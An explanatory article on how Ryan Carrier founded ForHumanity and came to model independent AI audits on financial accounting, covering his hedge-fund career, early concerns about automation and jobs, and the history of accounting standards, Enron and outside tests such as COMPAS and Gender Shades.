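# How Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity and turned it towards auditing AI, 2016 to 2018

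## From a commodities fund to a nonprofit: the founding in 2016

ForHumanity is a US nonprofit that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems. Ryan Carrier founded it in 2016 after about 25 years in finance and runs it as executive director. Volunteers from many countries draft the rules. ForHumanity describes its purpose on its website as studying the "downside risk" of such systems and reducing it where possible.

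Downside risk, a term from Carrier's old trade, means the chance and size of bad outcomes, considered apart from the expected benefits. In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, Carrier said he considers AI's downside risks separately from its benefits because the people who promote AI already talk about the benefits and need no help with that.

An independent audit is a check by an outside party against rules that party did not write, and others can rely on its result. For example, an accounting firm compares a company's books with published accounting rules, and investors who have never seen the books can then put some trust in the figures. Carrier's *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (2019) proposed the same arrangement for AI. A company that checks itself against its own principles of responsible AI is not being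 independently audited, because it is not an outside party and it wrote the rules itself.

A public charity is a US nonprofit that is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and draws its support from the public. A private foundation is usually funded by one family or company.

### A career in financial products

Almost everything known about the first half of Carrier's career comes from biographies published after he founded ForHumanity. The organisation's page *Ryan Carrier* lists work in Standard & Poor's stock market index business and for the Emerging Markets Database of the International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank Group that deals with private companies. The latter job is presumably what Carrier means when he says that he worked at the World Bank. The page is undated, but nearly the same text accompanied AIhub's *The Machine Ethics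 Podcast* (2022). MIT Sloan Management Review's biography gives his rank at Standard & Poor's as vice president. Carrier also told Pondering AI that he had run a Wall Street trading desk for a time, but he did not name the firm.

The earliest dated record of Carrier is Opalesque's *Newly formed Nautical Capital launches absolute return commodity strategies*, from February 2010. Opalesque, a hedge fund news service, introduced him as a former Director of Commodity Investor Products at Macquarie, the Australian bank. Later biographies omit the word "commodity". ForHumanity describes him as responsible for Macquarie's whole Investor Products business in the late 2000s, and MIT Sloan Management Review calls him the director of that business. The 2010 job title is narrower, but it is the better guide to what he did there because it is the only one published close to the time.

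### Nautical Capital

Opalesque reported on Carrier's next employer, Nautical Capital, a New York asset manager that had launched in December 2009. David Henritze, previously a senior vice president at the brokerage Fimat USA, was chief executive. Carrier was chief investment officer, the person responsible for what a fund buys and sells. Raymond Murphy, a former fund manager at Graham Capital, was chief risk officer.

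The firm invested in commodities and offered "absolute return" strategies, which aim to make money whether the market rises or falls. Some were systematic, with trades decided by fixed rules, and others were discretionary, with trades decided by a manager. *Nautical Capital Management LLC Launches Commodity-Based Funds*, the launch announcement carried by the trade site HedgeCo.net, lists the intended clients as institutions, endowments, family offices and funds that invest in other funds. Henritze wanted investors to think of Nautical for commodities as they thought of Fidelity for shares and PIMCO for bonds.

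Nautical also planned two exchange-traded funds, whose shares would trade on a stock exchange like a company's. One was to trade crude oil and the other natural gas, and both were due in the second quarter of 2010. Opalesque reported that the team had "raised" $20 million for them, but according to the announcement on HedgeCo.net, the firm had secured a $20 million "commitment", or promise of money. PLANADVISER's *Nautical Capital Management Introduces Commodity-Based Funds*, which openly draws on a press release, also uses the word "commitment". All these reports seem to go back to the firm's own announcement, so they don't independently confirm one another, and the firm had an interest in promoting its funds. They are good evidence of who held which post and what the firm intended, but not that either fund ever traded or that the strategies made money.

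Carrier later described the business much more modestly. He told Pondering AI that he had spent the eight years before ForHumanity running his own hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy and institutional clients, and by 2016 he was winding it up. He said he "survived, but didn't thrive at" it, and he makes a point of saying so because people who hear "hedge fund" tend to assume that he made a fortune and is now giving some of it back.

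The interview is undated, but Carrier looks back on the Biden administration's trade regulators and "the last election", and he treats August 2026, when much of the European Union's AI Act was due to apply, as still some way off. He was therefore speaking between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, at least eight years after the events. Some of what he says about the fund matches reports from 2010 only loosely.

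The eight years are hard to reconcile with the firm's launch in December 2009, since it had been running for seven years at most by the end of 2016. Eight years before 2016 is 2008, when by ForHumanity's account Carrier may still have been at Macquarie. He could be counting the time it took to set up the firm, or rounding. The ownership is also uncertain, as the launch reports do not cover it. ForHumanity says that he "owned and operated" Nautical, while in 2010 he was one of three senior managers and not the chief executive. Both can be true, since an investment chief can own a firm, and Henritze may have left at some point.

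Whether the fund used AI matters more, because Carrier's claim to have understood the technology in 2016 rests on it. He says that he and his colleagues developed AI during those years to help them manage money, and ForHumanity calls Nautical a quantitative hedge fund that used AI algorithms. None of the launch reports mentions AI. They refer to systematic strategies and "quantitative modeling", but neither necessarily involves AI. A rule as simple as buying oil whenever its price rises above its average for the past 200 days would count as a systematic strategy. But Carrier says the AI work happened during the life of the fund, not at its launch, so it would not be expected to appear in an announcement from the firm's first months. His claim is plausible but has no outside support.

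### The reasons Carrier gives

Carrier calls the hedge fund "part of the formation story". Its end left him in 2016 with some knowledge of AI and, presumably, some free time. The main reason he gives for founding ForHumanity is the difference between how finance and technology treat risk. In finance, he told Pondering AI, "we live and breathe risk management". In technology he saw the opposite, which he sums up with Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". He describes himself as a capitalist at heart and is happy to see a stodgy business model broken, but he objects when people, communities and elections are what break. He compares technology to cars in the 1920s and airlines in the 1940s, before enough people had died for anyone to insist on safety rules.

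Carrier's background in finance shows in a much later example, where he compares the cost of a precaution with the cost of a loss, as a risk manager would. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to pay the state of Texas $1.4 billion over its handling of biometric data. Carrier says he is certain that obeying the law would have cost far less, perhaps closer to a hundredth of that.

The contrast makes finance look better at managing risk than it was. Banks with large risk departments had helped cause the crisis of 2008, the year before Nautical opened. The contrast also overlooks who suffers the loss. A fund and its investors have their own reasons to take care, because they lose money when the fund manages its downside risk badly. But much of the damage from a harmful AI product falls on people with no stake in the company that released it, so a firm could manage its own risks very well and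 still leave those people exposed.

Carrier's own example shows this. He admits that he does not know what Meta earned from the practice, and allows that it might have been $5 billion. If so, paying $1.4 billion would have been a good trade financially. He answers that no company's business model should include making money by breaking the law. That is a moral argument, which financial risk management cannot supply. He does seem to see the gap, because he says that an account of downside risk has to include everyone a system affects, which is a wider idea of risk than a commodities fund uses.

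He also points to particular harms. He told the podcast that in 2016 "we had Cambridge Analytica", Facebook was influencing elections, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot turned racist within 24 hours.

Tay fits the date exactly. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist messages. It was an obvious case for someone about to start an organisation concerned with AI risk, because a large company had released a system without preparing adequately for what the public would do with it.

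Cambridge Analytica is harder to reconcile with a founding in 2016. The firm, a British political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not consented, and worked for US presidential campaigns in the 2016 election. The Guardian had reported part of this in December 2015, in connection with Senator Ted Cruz's campaign, so someone who followed the news closely could have known something about it. But the scandal now known by the firm's name broke in March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described its methods to British and US newspapers. The wider argument about Facebook and elections became prominent only after the US vote in November 2016, and Facebook did not disclose until September 2017 that Russian operators had bought political advertisements on its site. Carrier does not give the month in which he started ForHumanity.

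Carrier says only that these harms were occurring in 2016, which is correct about the conduct itself. His list is less reliable as a record of what moved him at the time, because someone telling the story in the mid-2020s would naturally mention the best-known scandal of the period, whether or not it had been on his mind. Tay is the only example on his list that the whole public could have known about for most of 2016.

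The remaining reason is personal: he says he "got scared" when he thought of the future his two young sons would grow up in.

### What existed in 2016

By his own account, Carrier then "started a nonprofit public charity with no money and no plan". The phrase combines several events that US law treats separately. Anyone can begin work under a name at any time. A nonprofit corporation exists once a state accepts its papers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, may not recognize it as a tax-exempt charity until much later.

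The public listings for ForHumanity give a date only for its tax ruling. Gudsy's *Forhumanity Inc*, an entry in an online nonprofit directory, lists ForHumanity Inc of Thornwood, New York, as a 501(c)(3) organisation with a ruling date of April 2025. PlainCharity's *FORHUMANITY INC* gives the same month and refers to the IRS's master file of exempt organisations. Neither listing gives an incorporation date, an earlier ruling or a reason for the 2025 date.

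ForHumanity's own descriptions do not settle its legal status in 2016 either. Carrier called it a non-profit in February 2019 and asked readers to donate. In an undated GoFundMe appeal, ForHumanity called itself a "501(c)(3) tax-exempt public charity". The appeal links to Carrier's article of February 2019, so it cannot be older than that. The only evidence for the 2016 date is therefore what Carrier and his organisation have said. There is no particular reason to doubt them if 2016 means the year he began, rather than the year of any legal act.

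Two sources trace ForHumanity's interest in auditing to that first year, which is hard to reconcile with "no plan". MIT Sloan Management Review says Carrier launched ForHumanity with the goal of using independent audits to reduce the risks of AI, and *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, ForHumanity's page for its audit programme, gives 2016 as the programme's start date. But ForHumanity's biography of Carrier says he founded the organisation and then focused on audit as "one means" of reducing risk. Carrier himself is definite that when he started, "It was just the mission statement," as he told Pondering AI. Founders do like to describe humble beginnings, but short biographies very often read an organisation's present work back into its founding.

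## The early mission: jobs, rights and freedoms

By Carrier's account, ForHumanity had only a mission statement in 2016. The version on ForHumanity's website has three parts: "to examine and analyze the downside risks" of "the ubiquitous advance of AI & Automation", to "engage in risk mitigation", and to "ensure the optimal outcome… ForHumanity".

The earliest dated copy of the statement is in *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, in September 2021. Part of the wording is older. In an interview that seems to date from 2020, Carrier told Luca Flurin Brunner, who ran the Swiss technology foundation CognitiveValley, that "the ubiquitous advance of AI and Automation" had first set him thinking. The only evidence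 linking the statement to 2016 is Carrier's own account.

The first clause commits ForHumanity to research without specifying a remedy, and the second commits it to act where it can. ForHumanity's undated GoFundMe appeal uses the words "where possible", and Carrier says "wherever we can" when he recites the mission in MOSTLY AI's *How to effectively audit AI with Ryan Carrier*, a podcast episode from about early 2023. So there could be risks that ForHumanity studied but could do little about.

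The third clause is the boldest, since a charity without money can't ensure an outcome for humanity. When Carrier explains it aloud, he presents it as a theory that the more risk people remove from these tools, the more benefit is left. That is true only if removing the risk also removes little of the benefit. Suppose the maker of a tool that spots tumours has to check it for bias for three months. Patients scanned in those months lose something, even if later patients gain more. Carrier accepts the delay. He told Pondering AI that a product ready in February might have to wait until May. He also said there is no evidence that regulation stifles innovation, but there is some. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by about half after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect.

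### Why Carrier recommends no bans

Because Carrier leaves the benefits of AI to its promoters, ForHumanity considers only the downsides and can't judge whether a given system is worth having. It would be odd for such an organisation to campaign for bans, and Carrier says, "We don't recommend prohibitions of any kind." The quote comes from Busted Cubicle's *Call to Action*, an undated article on a careers site, which must date from late 2022 or later because it mentions ChatGPT. He wants "to accept technology where it is", and he thinks AI is "coming regardless".

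Carrier told MOSTLY AI that he agreed with the EU AI Act's bans on some uses of AI, and that every nation has the right to refuse a technology. He also said that a system likely to do people severe harm should "maybe" be illegal. He added that ForHumanity does not support legal personhood for machines, or AI that owns assets, controls currencies or holds intellectual property, which comes close to recommending a ban.

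The two interviews are consistent if Carrier means that governments decide what may exist and ForHumanity writes rules for what they allow. But both interviews took place years after the founding, and nothing shows what he thought about bans in 2016.

### The early list of concerns

Carrier told MOSTLY AI that "for the better part of four years" ForHumanity was "just me exploring risks to humans associated with AI". He listed technological unemployment, the future of work, rights and freedoms in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", transhumanism and data ownership. The World Economic Forum popularised "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2016 as a slogan for the spread of AI, robotics and biotechnology. Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to go beyond the natural limits of their bodies and minds. On data ownership, Carrier asked whether people should own the data about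 themselves, and whether that would be part of the solution.

The five items are more a reading list than a programme, and two of them are about work. "Just me" may be a slight understatement. According to ForHumanity's website, Steve Banowit, who has worked with start-ups, Wall Street banks and international bodies, joined the board of directors in 2017. Carrier could still have done all the research himself, but a board suggests that ForHumanity already had some formal structure by then.

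ForHumanity still included jobs in its description of itself long after audit had become its main work. Its *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from October 2024, says in the introduction that the organisation examines the impact of AI and automation "on jobs, society, our rights, and our freedoms".

The short profile above Brunner's interview goes further, saying that ForHumanity was founded to examine "specific and existential risks" and was developing "policy-level programs" as well as solutions for companies. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The profile is weak evidence that ForHumanity did serious work on either existential risks or policy programmes, because it names no examples and Carrier's answers in the interview are almost entirely about audit.

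No post or talk by Carrier on work, rights or children can be confidently dated to 2016–2018. The nearest candidate is "SafeAI: A Tool for Concerned Parents", a post on the site Becoming Human. ForHumanity links to it in its GoFundMe appeal but gives no date. ForHumanity planned to license the SAFEAI brand to companies that passed its audit, so the "tool" was probably a logo for parents to look for when choosing an app or a talking toy, though this is a guess from the title. If that is right, the post belongs with the audit plan and not with the wider exploration before it.

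Carrier had children in mind, as his sons were four and six in 2016. Children also feature in ForHumanity's later work. In 2021 Carrier and colleagues included special consideration for children among their requirements for ethical oversight, and they reported working with Britain on its Children's Code, which covers online services that children are likely to use.

### Automation and the owners of capital

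Carrier's argument about jobs survives only in a later version, in the Busted Cubicle article. He says there that the more human tasks a company automates, "the more you accrue return and earnings to the holders of capital". He adds that he could start a company today, hire nobody and invest only in machines and tools, which he calls "a problem".

He leaves out the steps, but an example can show them. A firm might have $10 million a year left after paying for its materials. It pays $6 million in wages, and the owners keep $4 million. The firm then buys software for $1 million a year that does half of the work, and lays off half of its staff. Wages fall to $3 million and the owners keep $6 million, although the firm's sales haven't changed. Of the $3 million that the workers lost, $2 million went to the owners and $1 million to the software company, which also has owners.

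In the past, a firm that wanted to double its output had to hire, and its workers shared in the growth. Now it may only need another software licence. The extreme case is the company with no employees that Carrier describes, where all the income goes to people who own income-earning assets. Most people own few such assets and live on wages, which is presumably why he calls it a problem.

This argument about who gets the money doesn't require mass unemployment, because wages could shrink as a share of income even if everyone kept a job.

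Economists usually reply that the example stops too early. If rival firms buy the same software, competition pushes prices down, and part of the owners' $2 million goes to customers, who spend it on things other people are paid to make. New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of US workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. The reply fits history well, but it is weaker against Carrier's extreme case, because if machines can also do the new jobs, the customers' spending creates no work for people. Carrier himself is less certain about the future than his example suggests. He says, in a fund manager's terms, that AI is "increasing the volatility in the range of outcomes", meaning that things could go very well or very badly.

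### The forecasts of the time

Anyone who read about automation in 2016 would have come across two estimates of the share of jobs at risk, though nothing shows that Carrier relied on either. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their estimate was the same for the United States and for the average across 21 countries.

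The gap comes mostly from what they counted. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needed. They counted everyone in an occupation that scored above 70% as at high risk.

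Arntz and her colleagues kept the 70% threshold but used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. People with the same job title did quite different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact, both of which machines then handled badly.

The task-based method is better, since employers automate tasks, not job titles. But the 9% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a job with a score of 65% counts as safe. A 2018 OECD study estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk and that another 32% would change substantially. All of these figures measure what machines could do, not whether firms would find automation worth paying for or how many new jobs would appear.

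*Technological Unemployment* (2018), a Slate Star Codex blog review of the evidence, reported that the share of prime-age American men in the workforce fell from about 97% in the 1950s to about 88% by 2018. The decline also occurred in other Western countries. Much of this decline, which people have in mind when they worry about technological unemployment, came decades before modern AI, so AI can't be the main cause.

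Studies from 2025 and 2026 show little effect of AI on overall employment and a possible effect on young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Yale's Budget Lab found no visible disruption across the US labour market in 2025, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. In March 2026 economists at Anthropic, which sells AI, reported no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some sign that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Higher interest rates could explain part of that. If AI is the cause, the pattern looks more like Carrier's example of a company that doesn't hire than a wave of layoffs. These studies also came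 too early to measure the effects of the much stronger systems of late 2026.

### What an audit of one company can reach

An audit can address a harm when one company causes it, the company could have acted differently, and an auditor can find evidence of what it did. Bias in hiring meets these conditions. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which checks whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. If a hiring tool picks 50 of every 100 white men who apply and 30 of every 100 Black women, the women's rate is only 60% of the men's. Carrier told MOSTLY AI that such a result doesn't prove unfairness. The company may have advertised in the wrong places, or its process may be biased, and it has to find out which. The auditor checks that the company followed the required steps and leaves judges and juries to decide whether the result was fair.

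Privacy and cybersecurity qualify for the same reasons. In 2021 Carrier and colleagues listed seven types of risk that ForHumanity's audit criteria addressed: bias, legal risk, ethical risk, unreliable models, cybersecurity, control and safety, and privacy. The list does not include job losses, although the same document asks companies to consider risks to communities and markets, which is much less than preventing them.

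A call centre could replace 2,000 people with a chatbot that treats callers equally, guards their data and tells them they are talking to a machine. The chatbot could pass an audit on all three points, and the 2,000 people would still be out of work. If a thousand companies did the same, each could pass its own audit while the economy lost two million jobs. Audits might even speed up the losses. Carrier told Brunner that he aimed to make safe AI profitable and dangerous AI costly, and a call centre would want to buy a safe, profitable chatbot.

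Alexandra Ebert, who interviewed Carrier for MOSTLY AI, raised a related problem when she asked about harms that are mild for each person but very widespread, such as those of social media. He answered that ForHumanity scores every risk by both severity and likelihood, so a minor harm that is likely to affect many people still counts. That works for one large platform but doesn't help when the harm is the combined result of many companies' reasonable decisions.

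By early 2023, ForHumanity was writing audit criteria for 58 uses of AI in employment decisions. These criteria can affect who gets a job, but not how many jobs there are.

Audits can partly address several of the other early concerns. An auditor can check whether a company had permission to use someone's data, but only a legislature can decide who owns it. Similarly, an auditor can test for a right once the law has defined it. For existential risk, an auditor could check that a developer had tested its controls, but someone would first have to know which tests show that a very powerful system is safe, and the most reckless developer could decline the audit. An audit can't settle how far people should go in altering themselves.

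Addressing job losses across an economy takes government action, such as taxing capital, retraining workers or supporting people's incomes. Such proposals would naturally have belonged among the "policy-level programs" in Brunner's profile.

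## Why ForHumanity chose audit: the example of financial accounting

ForHumanity worked on a remedy that could begin without government action. Carrier modelled Independent Audit of AI Systems, ForHumanity's programme of audit rules, on financial accounting. He believed that accountants had agreed on rules among themselves in the 1970s and that governments had then made those rules law. That order is largely backwards, which matters because ForHumanity hoped to follow the same sequence.

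### Dating the choice

ForHumanity gives 2016 as the programme's start date, but Carrier remembers having no plan that year. The first full plan with a firm date is an article Carrier published on 12 February 2019. He had evidently been working on it for a while, since it already has five subject areas, a procedure for approving rules, a brand and a source of income. It also cites Google's AI principles, from June 2018, and the EU's draft ethics guidelines, from December 2018. He therefore finished the text no earlier than December 2018, but he could have added these references to an older argument.

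Carrier recalled exploring risks alone for "the better part of four years", which would mean he continued until about 2020, a year after the audit plan. He is probably counting up to the arrival of volunteers. In AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, which seems to date from 2024, he said that the organisation had grown from one person in March 2020 to more than 2,200 members. If he is counting up to then, he spent at least the last year of that period exploring risks and planning audits at the same time.

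Carrier therefore chose audit sometime between 2016 and early 2019, probably by the end of 2018. He told Brunner how he arrived at audit but not when, and he mentioned no other remedy he had considered. ForHumanity's tax return for 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, still lists the original mission of examining downside risk as its purpose and leaves out audit.

### Why people trust company accounts

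Carrier told Brunner that he had looked for something in business that people already trust, and settled on company accounts. By his estimate, people accept 99.9% of the numbers without question. He credits this to rules the whole industry has agreed on, auditors who have trained and passed exams, and liability for auditors who sign off on false accounts.

Shared accounting rules let investors compare companies. Suppose a software firm sells a three-year subscription for $3 million and receives the cash upfront. Without a shared rule, it could report all $3 million as revenue this year, while a rival with an identical sale reported $1 million in each of three years. Auditors have the training to notice when a firm has broken the rule, and their liability gives them a reason to object because, as Carrier puts it, they have "little or no upside" from a false statement and "everything to lose".

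Carrier thinks the same arrangement could create trust in AI. A rule might require a bank to test whether its lending model treats men and women differently before using it. A trained auditor would know whether the test was sound, and could be sued for certifying a test that never happened. The bank's customers could then rely on the audit without studying the model themselves.

Carrier made a second argument on Pondering AI, about human nature. Most people intend to do careful work, he said, but they get busy, or the boss wants the product next week. They finish the job when they know that someone from outside will check it, as pupils do for a teacher. He therefore doesn't think a company's own red team, the staff who try to make its systems misbehave, is enough. This argument is in some ways better than the one about trust, because it would hold even if the public never heard of the audit.

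In *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, Carrier (2021) listed some obvious differences between a set of accounts and an AI system. Accounting is a narrow and deep subject, and much of what an auditor learned in the 1970s would still be useful. An AI audit covers law, ethics and cybersecurity, so it would usually take a team of specialists. The technology also changes so quickly that he compares it to rewriting the tax code every few years.

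More training and frequent revision would help with these practical difficulties. It is harder to see what would replace the outside evidence that financial auditors use. If a company says it has $40 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. An auditor of a hiring tool has no comparable outside party to confirm that the tool is fair, and people disagree about what fairness means.

### The law came first

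In his 2019 article Carrier wrote that the major accounting firms "came together" in 1973 and formed the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The result, he said, was Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, eventually made compulsory for listed companies. He told Brunner that the 1973 agreement was "both necessary and sufficient" for governments to do this, and that in 1975 the SEC required annual audits of all publicly traded companies.

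Congress had in fact created the duty four decades earlier. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the SEC and gave it the power to require certified annual reports from companies listed on stock exchanges, which it did. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting rules to many larger companies whose shares traded off the exchanges. It is unclear what Carrier meant by 1975, since the main securities law passed that year dealt mostly with brokers and trading.

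GAAP is also older than FASB. According to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*, the SEC authorised the private sector in 1938 to set accounting standards but kept authority over them. A committee of the accountants' professional institute took this on in 1939, and the Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959. By about 1970, corporate scandals had led critics to call the board's rules inadequate. In 1971 the institute appointed a panel under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, and the panel recommended an independent foundation with a full-time board.

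That board, FASB, began work in 1973, and in December of that year the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative. The SEC (2003) later reaffirmed that status. The accounting profession was handing over a job it had done itself since 1939, and FASB's members had to give up their positions at accounting firms, so it is misleading to say that the firms came together to form FASB.

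The profession gave up this control partly out of fear. The SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Standards and Ethical Duty* quotes a 1974 speech in which an SEC commissioner, A. A. Sommer, recalled that prominent accountants had repeatedly worried that the SEC would use its powers to impose uniform rules. By 2021 Carrier knew about this fear. He quoted John Biegler, a member of the Wheat panel, who suspected that its members saw their work as a "last chance" to keep standard-setting in private hands. Carrier called FASB's creation "a form of self-preservation". But he was making a point about inclusion, that seven white men could not write AI rules for everyone. He didn't discuss the other implication, that the accountants acted because a regulator could have taken over.

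In the United States, then, the law required companies to be audited, which created a need for common rules. Private bodies wrote those rules under a regulator that could have written them itself. This history weakens the case for Carrier's hope that voluntary rules would lead to law. In 2018 AI companies had no general duty to be audited, and no regulator was about to write audit rules for them.

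Some history supports Carrier's view. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926, before any federal law required them. International accounting standards, which Carrier also mentions, are an even better example. A private committee began writing them in 1973, and the EU required listed companies to use them from 2005. So private practice can become law, although the accounting standards took about thirty years to do so, and the companies already had to have auditors.

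Both precedents also depended on investors, who lose money if the accounts are wrong and can refuse to invest without an audit. A job applicant has no similar power over the company whose software rejects her, and usually doesn't know what software it used. An AI company's large customers could insist on an audit, but they would be protecting themselves first. I therefore expect voluntary AI audits to spread more slowly than voluntary financial audits did, and to depend more on the law.

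Farley and Lansang (2025) similarly argue in *AI Auditing* that the field lacks accepted standards and legal mandates, and that governments should require audits. Carrier has moved towards this view, and told AI Data & Analytics Network that every high-risk AI system should have to pass an independent audit. In that interview, he was proudest of a scheme, then under review by European data protection authorities, that certifies compliance with the EU's privacy law. Here too, the law had provided for such certificates before the scheme existed.

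A mandate doesn't guarantee audits either. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audit reports from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to press for audits of leading AI developers' models.

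### Enron and WorldCom

Financial audits sometimes fail badly, as Carrier acknowledged in 2019. He expected AI audits to reduce harm considerably overall but not to eliminate fraud, just as accounting rules had not prevented the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Carrier gave a fuller answer in an article for Communications of the ACM, which was on ForHumanity's website by February 2021 as *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting for it. Carrier argues that Andersen was no longer independent, because it was checking arrangements it had helped to design and stood to lose a large client if it objected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to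 the public companies they audit. ForHumanity would adopt this reformed system from the start. Carrier adds that determined fraudsters will always find a way around transparent rules, because they can see what they have to get around.

The point about consulting is good, but he is less convincing when he calls Enron an extreme outlier and contrasts it with the "99.99% of regular audits". An audit that misses a fraud looks like an audit of an honest company until somebody else finds the fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large US corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004, and found that auditors had exposed only about 10% of them. WorldCom, a telecoms company, inflated its profits by recording running costs as investments. Its internal audit staff uncovered the scheme, which its outside auditor, again Andersen, had missed.

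Enron is also a problem for Carrier's argument about liability, because liability works much better when it falls on the people who make the decision. Andersen's survival was at stake, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But the partners in charge of the Enron account gained from keeping the client happy, while the eventual loss fell on tens of thousands of their colleagues.

Clear rules can lead companies to aim for the letter of a rule. Under the accounting rules of Enron's time, a company could keep certain partnerships off its books if outsiders put in at least 3% of the capital, among other conditions. The auditor's check on that figure had a yes or no answer, and Enron built partnerships to reach it, though some fell short. ForHumanity wanted AI rules with only two possible results, so it would face the same problem.

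Sarbanes-Oxley also changed who oversees auditors. The profession had run its own oversight board since 1977, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board succeeded it in 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society. The new board can inspect and discipline audit firms. Much of the case for trusting auditors since Enron depends on this oversight, but Carrier's three reasons for trusting accounts don't include it. In May 2021 he proposed a similar oversight body for AI auditing, a government-appointed service that would accredit auditors and publish a list of those it had suspended.

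### Ethics principles and outside tests

Carrier presented audit as the next step after the ethics principles of the previous few years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. IEEE, the engineers' association, released drafts of its much longer *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2017. Carrier called the IEEE document "the Gold Standard", but he told Brunner that discussions in this field too often produced "high-minded ideals or even platitudes".

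Under one of the Asilomar principles, if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. An auditor can't check that as it stands, but could check compliance with a rule that a company must record every decision, with the inputs and the version of the model, and keep each record for two years. This rule covers less than the principle, because a company could keep perfect records of a model that nobody understands.

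Others had similar ideas. A British parliamentary committee's May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, discussed "audit and certification" separately from "principles and codes", and IEEE started its own certification programme later that year. Carrier was unusual mainly in how closely he followed the accounting model.

Meanwhile, journalists and academics were testing systems already in use, without waiting for rules or permission. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who faced no new charges, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

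In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to test three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released better versions.

People often call such studies audits. The usage comes from social science, where researchers send matched applicants to landlords or employers to see whether they get the same treatment. Carrier uses the word more strictly. In *How Do We Audit AI?*, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman recalls Carrier telling him to stop calling his own work "audits" and explaining how audits differ from assessments.

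An outside test measures what a system does to people, while ForHumanity's kind of audit checks whether a company followed the rules. The two can produce different results. Suppose a rule had required face-recognition companies to measure their error rates by sex and skin colour before release. A company could have measured a 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women, filed the result, released the product and still passed the audit. To prevent this, the rule would have needed a maximum error rate, which someone would have had to choose.

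The choice can be very difficult, as the argument over COMPAS showed. Its maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend, so 60% of its flags are right in both groups. But among people who would not reoffend, it has wrongly flagged 40% in the first group (20 of 50) and only 10% in the second (8 of 80). Researchers soon proved that, when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be equally likely in each group to flag people wrongly, to miss reoffenders and to be right when it flags someone. An auditor can apply whichever standard the rules contain, but can't find out by auditing which standard is right.

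Compliance auditors can examine what outsiders can't see, such as a company's internal records. Outside testers also run legal risks. Farley and Lansang report that some testers fear prosecution under US computer crime law if they collect data from a website against its terms of service.

Financial auditors use both methods. They check a company's procedures, for example whether two people must approve each large payment, and they test the figures directly by writing to banks and counting stock in warehouses. An AI auditor who copied accounting this closely would run a test like the one in *Gender Shades* on the company's own system.

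## The first full plan: how the SAFEAI audit was meant to work

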